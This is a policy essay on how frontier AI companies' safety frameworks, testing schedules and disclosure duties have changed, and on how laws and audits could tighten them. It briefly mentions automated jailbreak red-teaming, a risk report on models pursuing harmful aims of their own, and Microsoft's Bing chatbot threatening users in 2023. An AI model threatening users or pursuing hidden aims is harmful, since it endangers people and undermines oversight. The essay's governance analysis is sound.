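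The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic made the strictest commitments in its safety policy conditional on what competitors do. In the earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Under the new version, if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its competitors have strong protections, it will delay development until it has made its own case for safety. Otherwise it promises to "strongly consider" a pause.

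In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if one careful company stopped and the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic (2026), in a post announcing the change, adds that a single company might be unable to build some of the protections. The tests had also become inconclusive. Anthropic's models now do well on most of the biology tests that it can run "quickly and easily", so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but they don't prove that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

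Cheap tests helped show that weak models were safe, but were much less useful once models got stronger. The remaining evidence is slow and expensive to gather, and automation has done little to change that.

Anthropic has replaced its old promise with a risk report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The chief executive and one other officer decide whether the case for safety is good enough. An outside expert must review a report if it covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewer has 30 days and may receive the report up to a week after the board does, so the comments can arrive after the decision. Anthropic also commissions a yearly review of whether it followed its own procedures. This review looks at "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes",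 which fits Power's idea of auditing the system rather than the work.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever a model's effective computing power doubled, and barred the release of any model that still posed more than a "medium" risk after safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced it, relies on automated evaluations that can keep up with frequent releases, backed by slower studies with experts. As Fortune (2025) reported, OpenAI can now release a "high risk" model if it has taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, welcomes the attention to models that misbehave inside the company, but objects that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance.

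In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply the framework to a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that the model had a critical ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI disclosed this within a day of reaching that conclusion. It has since released models under the Astra name, so the finding did not block release permanently.

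Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires an assessment before a new frontier model's first release outside the company. Later versions of the model need another assessment only if they have meaningful new abilities that could undermine the earlier case for safety. Google can use automated benchmarks as a lighter check for such abilities. Before release, an internal body must find the remaining risk acceptable, and it may consider that rivals already offer similar models with weaker protections.

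Google also tightened some rules in the April 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It added lower thresholds for risks that are significant but not severe, and raised the recommended security for several kinds of dangerous model. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, describes this version as an improvement overall but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

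| Company | Testing schedule in the first version | Schedule now | Who can hold up a release | Main loosening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every three months, or sooner if computing power rises fourfold | Risk reports every three to six months, plus an analysis of much stronger models | Chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy | The promise to stop no longer applies regardless of rivals |
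| OpenAI | Every doubling of computing power | Before major releases | Company leadership, with internal advice | "High risk" models can go out with safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Every sixfold rise in computing power, or three months of further training | Before a new model's first release, then after meaningful gains | An internal governance body | No fixed testing interval |

All three companies moved from fixed schedules towards judgement for reasons other than cost, just as tests became cheap enough to run every week. Anthropic says frequent tests took staff time away from better ones, which makes reading and design the bottleneck here too.

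### A threshold met in November

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research enough to double overall progress. The company revised the definition in July 2026, admitting that the threshold had been hard to define precisely. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this finding on what it expects from future models. The day before, it had stated in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

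Outside review is mandatory only if a particular model crosses the threshold. A company-wide forecast may not trigger that requirement, although Anthropic could still ask for a review.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive from the same month, describes the company's recent steps as voluntary. The pause is stricter than anything a test result automatically required, which supports the case for trusting companies' judgement. But Anthropic can end it without meeting any published standard.

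### More evidence in less time

Automation has let companies produce more evidence in less time. Criddle (2025) reported in the *Financial Times* article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to test new OpenAI models. A person who tested GPT-4, released in 2023, said testers had six months and found some dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI attributed the shorter schedule partly to automated tests.

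Those accounts come from a few people at one company, and competition would have pushed OpenAI to move faster anyway. They still matter because OpenAI itself gave automation as a reason for spending less time on testing. If a round of tests that took 20 days now takes two, a developer can release 18 days earlier with the same results, or use the 20 days to run ten rounds. Faster tests don't help with a fault that people notice only after weeks of using the model.

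Published evidence has grown a great deal. Anthropic's report on its Claude 3 models in March 2024 ran to 42 pages, and the one on Claude 4 in May 2025 to 120. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, spends about 60 pages on a single danger, that a model might pursue harmful aims of its own. It breaks the case for safety into eight claims, lists ways in which they could be wrong, and includes a review of the argument by Claude. A reader can dispute a particular claim, which is hard to do with a table of scores. (Claude's review is less reassuring, since it comes from the same family of models.)

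Automation's clearest success has been in finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic aimed to build a red-teaming method that found at least as much as all the outside researchers it pays for jailbreaks. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that an automated system met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The company compared the system with rewards programmes that had tested its biological weapons safeguards between April and September.

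Thirteen days later, Anthropic moved the goal to its archive. This is routine, and nothing suggests that the company stopped using the system. But under a ratchet, Anthropic would have made the new performance the minimum and set a harder goal. Its promise to keep its protections against misuse for weapons "equally or more robust" over time is closer to a ratchet.

### What the law requires

Anthropic says three laws or codes draw on ideas from company frameworks: the EU AI Act's code of practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Of these, only the European rules clearly require a test.

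Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them with methods "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, and must reduce the risks they find. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers that sign it report to the EU's AI Office and generally bring in outside evaluators. They also agree to release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable by criteria they write themselves.

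SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, release a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, and report serious incidents. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which gives it a legal reason to promise less. It may also rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and the reasons within 30 days.

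New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2025 that would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to a version that drops that ban and follows California's approach, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

In May, OpenAI (2026) responded to the new laws with a separate document explaining how its practices match SB 53 and the European code. The company calls its own framework the foundation and says some of its practices go beyond the law. This suggests that the laws mostly require what the leading companies were already doing, though they can still raise the standard for companies that were doing less.

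American federal policy has both tightened and loosened. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to share safety test results with the government, and President Trump revoked it when he returned to office. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported that Trump's June 2026 order created a voluntary clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. The order also called for voluntary government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement.

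In practice the government can block a model without defining a test for it, so the developer doesn't know what would get the model approved. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in *Lawfare*, describes the result as de facto licensing.

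Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord on 29 September. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as "nonbinding". On 3 December the companies and the administration's task force agreed on deadlines. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must set up an internal safety monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, with no penalty for missing the date. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) also mentions a January date for board reviews.

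| Rule | Must the developer test? | Must it disclose? | Must the model pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, with state-of-the-art methods | Yes, to the authorities | No fixed mark, but the developer must reduce the risks |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Yes, usually with outside evaluators | Yes, to the AI Office | Yes, by the developer's own criteria |
| California's SB 53 | No particular test | Yes, to the public and the state | No |
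| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No particular test | Yes, to the public and the state | No |
| June 2026 US order (voluntary) | The government may test | Yes, by giving access | Not on paper |
| White House accord (voluntary) | An outside auditor monitors safety | To the auditor | Not so far |

### Clauses that tighten by themselves

The AI Act's phrase "state of the art" is the clearest example of a requirement that can get stricter as methods improve. If most developers can afford to test a model in long, realistic tasks, a company that still used only short questions would struggle to defend its methods. But the AI Office has to declare that short questions are no longer enough, as with the American pollution limits that tighten only when an agency revises them. The code also gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. If companies treat that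 as a norm, it would keep testers from being given only a few days, however fast the software gets.

One clause in Anthropic's policy depends directly on cost. If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection, and Anthropic could match it for similar or less effort or cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to do so. This is close to Hand's formula, with the competitor's example used to prove that the precaution is not too burdensome. It also resembles Gibson's feedback, since one company's practice raises the standard another sets for itself. However, Anthropic doesn't promise to delay a release in the meantime, and nobody outside the company decides whether the clause applies.

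Computing thresholds tighten in a less useful way. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the AI Act presumes that a model is high-impact above 10²⁵. O'Keefe and Frazier point out that training a model with 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $100 million in 2023, and that falling prices steadily reduce the cost of crossing the threshold. If prices halved every two years, it would cost about $12.5 million by 2029. More developers would then come under the law, but none of them would have to provide better evidence. (California reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which limits the effect.)

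### New York City's hiring audits

New York City had already tried requiring a test without setting a pass mark. Since July 2023, the city has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer using such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants.

The auditor calculates impact ratios. If a tool selects 40% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 0.5. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The arithmetic is easy once the auditor has the data.

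In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%). Many of the rest may not have broken the law, which applies only if software substantially assists or replaces human decisions. Employers judge for themselves whether theirs does, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer ignored the law, decided it didn't apply, or used no such tool.

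The state comptroller's audit of the city's enforcement, published in December 2025, came closer to measuring violations. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The city had received only two complaints in two years, and its helpline operators misrouted three quarters of the auditors' test calls.

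Most employers in New York did not publish even a perfunctory audit, and the city rarely noticed. Although the audits were cheap, the public got little evidence because employers could decide that they were exempt and faced little risk if they were wrong. SB 53 avoids part of this problem because its coverage depends on a developer's computing power and revenue, which are easier to establish than how much a manager relies on a score. The White House accord names its six companies, so none of them can claim to be out of scope, but it has no penalties.

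### Disclosure first, or disclosure instead

Supporters of disclosure can reasonably argue that it has to come before thresholds. Anthropic set thresholds in 2023 and then found that it couldn't tell whether some models had crossed them. A legislator who set a pass mark today might choose a test that the next model makes useless. Several years of published risk reports would show which tests predict harm, and regulators could then base limits on those tests. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, also favours honesty about constraints over commitments that a company won't keep.

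But disclosure has also replaced existing limits. Anthropic added risk reports in the same revision that weakened its promise to stop. OpenAI abandoned its "medium" ceiling, and New York dropped a ban on unreasonably risky models before it took effect. GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to say about itself.

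If disclosure is a first step, regulators should begin to use the reports to set pass marks, and companies should find it harder to release a model with poor results. If it is a substitute, the reports will keep getting longer while developers continue to decide what is acceptable. Some movement towards pass marks has begun, but only as proposals. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft in which Anthropic proposed that the government could block models threatening more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Amodei's essay includes testing and auditing among five principles for a federal law. A limit on damage would still need a test that can predict the damage.

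### When a weak rule makes things worse

A weak rule can do harm even if everybody obeys it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist company that adapts it, for instance for hospitals. A regulator first sets a minimum safety level for one or both of them. Each can then spend money on safety and performance, and they share the revenue.

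Suppose that without any rule the developer delivers a model with a safety score of 60 and the specialist raises it to 70. The developer doesn't deliver a 40, because the specialist would then raise the score only to 50 and customers would buy less. Now the regulator requires the specialist to reach 65. The developer can deliver the 40 after all, since the specialist has to make up the difference. The final product scores 65, which is legal but less safe than before. (These scores illustrate the reasoning and do not come from the paper.)

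The result applies to weak rules that cover only the specialist, so it is not an argument against SB 53 or the AI Act, which regulate the developers. It fits New York City's hiring law better, since that law puts the duty on employers rather than on the companies that sell them the software. However, nobody has shown that the law made hiring tools more biased, and the model's companies always comply, unlike many of New York's employers. In the model, a strong enough standard for both companies can leave them both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its share. That resembles Anthropic's reason for wanting rules across the industry.

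Some people conclude that governments should wait until they know enough to write strong rules. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter predecessor of SB 53 in 2024, saying that regulation had to be based on empirical evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that waiting can prevent the evidence from appearing. Companies hold much of it and have little reason to publish anything embarrassing. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong.

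Casper and colleagues also point out that a good record can be falsely reassuring, since the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded. Nine successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28%, by the calculation used for AI tests.

Their solution is to separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, for example, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. A government that doesn't know how dangerous AI is has good reason to require records, tests and reports, which will help it find out. This argument supports requiring disclosure now but gives little guidance on when governments should also require AI systems to pass the tests.

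Their historical examples, tobacco and fossil fuels, are also one-sided. In both cases, industries used calls for more evidence to delay rules that proved necessary. But early action can also be hard to undo. Hospitals adopted fetal monitors before the first trial and kept them after the trial results were disappointing. Reporting rules are a safer way to act early, since a government can stop requiring a useless report more easily than it can recover evidence that nobody collected.

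### What would make the coming standards a ratchet

The accord's minimum standards, due in January, could require every company to have a testing team, an auditor and a written policy. All six companies could probably meet these requirements with small changes, and the requirements would not get harder to meet if testing became ten times cheaper.

A requirement would demand more testing as prices fall if it fixed a developer's spending rather than the number of tests. Suppose a developer must run 100,000 audits at $100 each, for a total of $10 million. If the price falls to $10, it can meet the same requirement for $1 million. If it must instead spend 1% of a $1 billion training budget on testing, it still spends $10 million but runs a million audits. Anthropic's discarded rule about 1% of computing power worked similarly. An automatability trigger would not have this effect, because it imposes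 a fixed requirement once the price is low.

A developer could easily abuse a spending rule by buying a million near-copies of one easy test, so the auditor would have to choose at least some of the scenarios and keep those private. Part of the budget would also have to pay people to read transcripts. If software flagged 1% of a million transcripts and each flagged one took 15 minutes to read, the reading would take 2,500 hours and cost about $250,000 at $100 an hour. That is a small part of a $10 million budget, but a company under pressure to release might well skip the reading.

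The standards would also need to specify, before testing begins, what result would delay a release, and someone other than the developer would have to judge whether it had occurred. The auditor's independence would then matter more. Anthropic's policy already bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company and teams that depend entirely on AI developers for their income. The accord could apply the same conditions to all six auditors.

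Finally, the requirement would have to be harder to lower than to raise. Anthropic can now publish a weaker policy on the day it takes effect, with its board's approval, and California gives developers 30 days after a change to explain it. A stricter rule might require a company to get the auditor's agreement and give several months' notice before running fewer tests or accepting worse results. The rule should still let the company drop a test that no longer predicts anything, provided the company spends the money on a better one.
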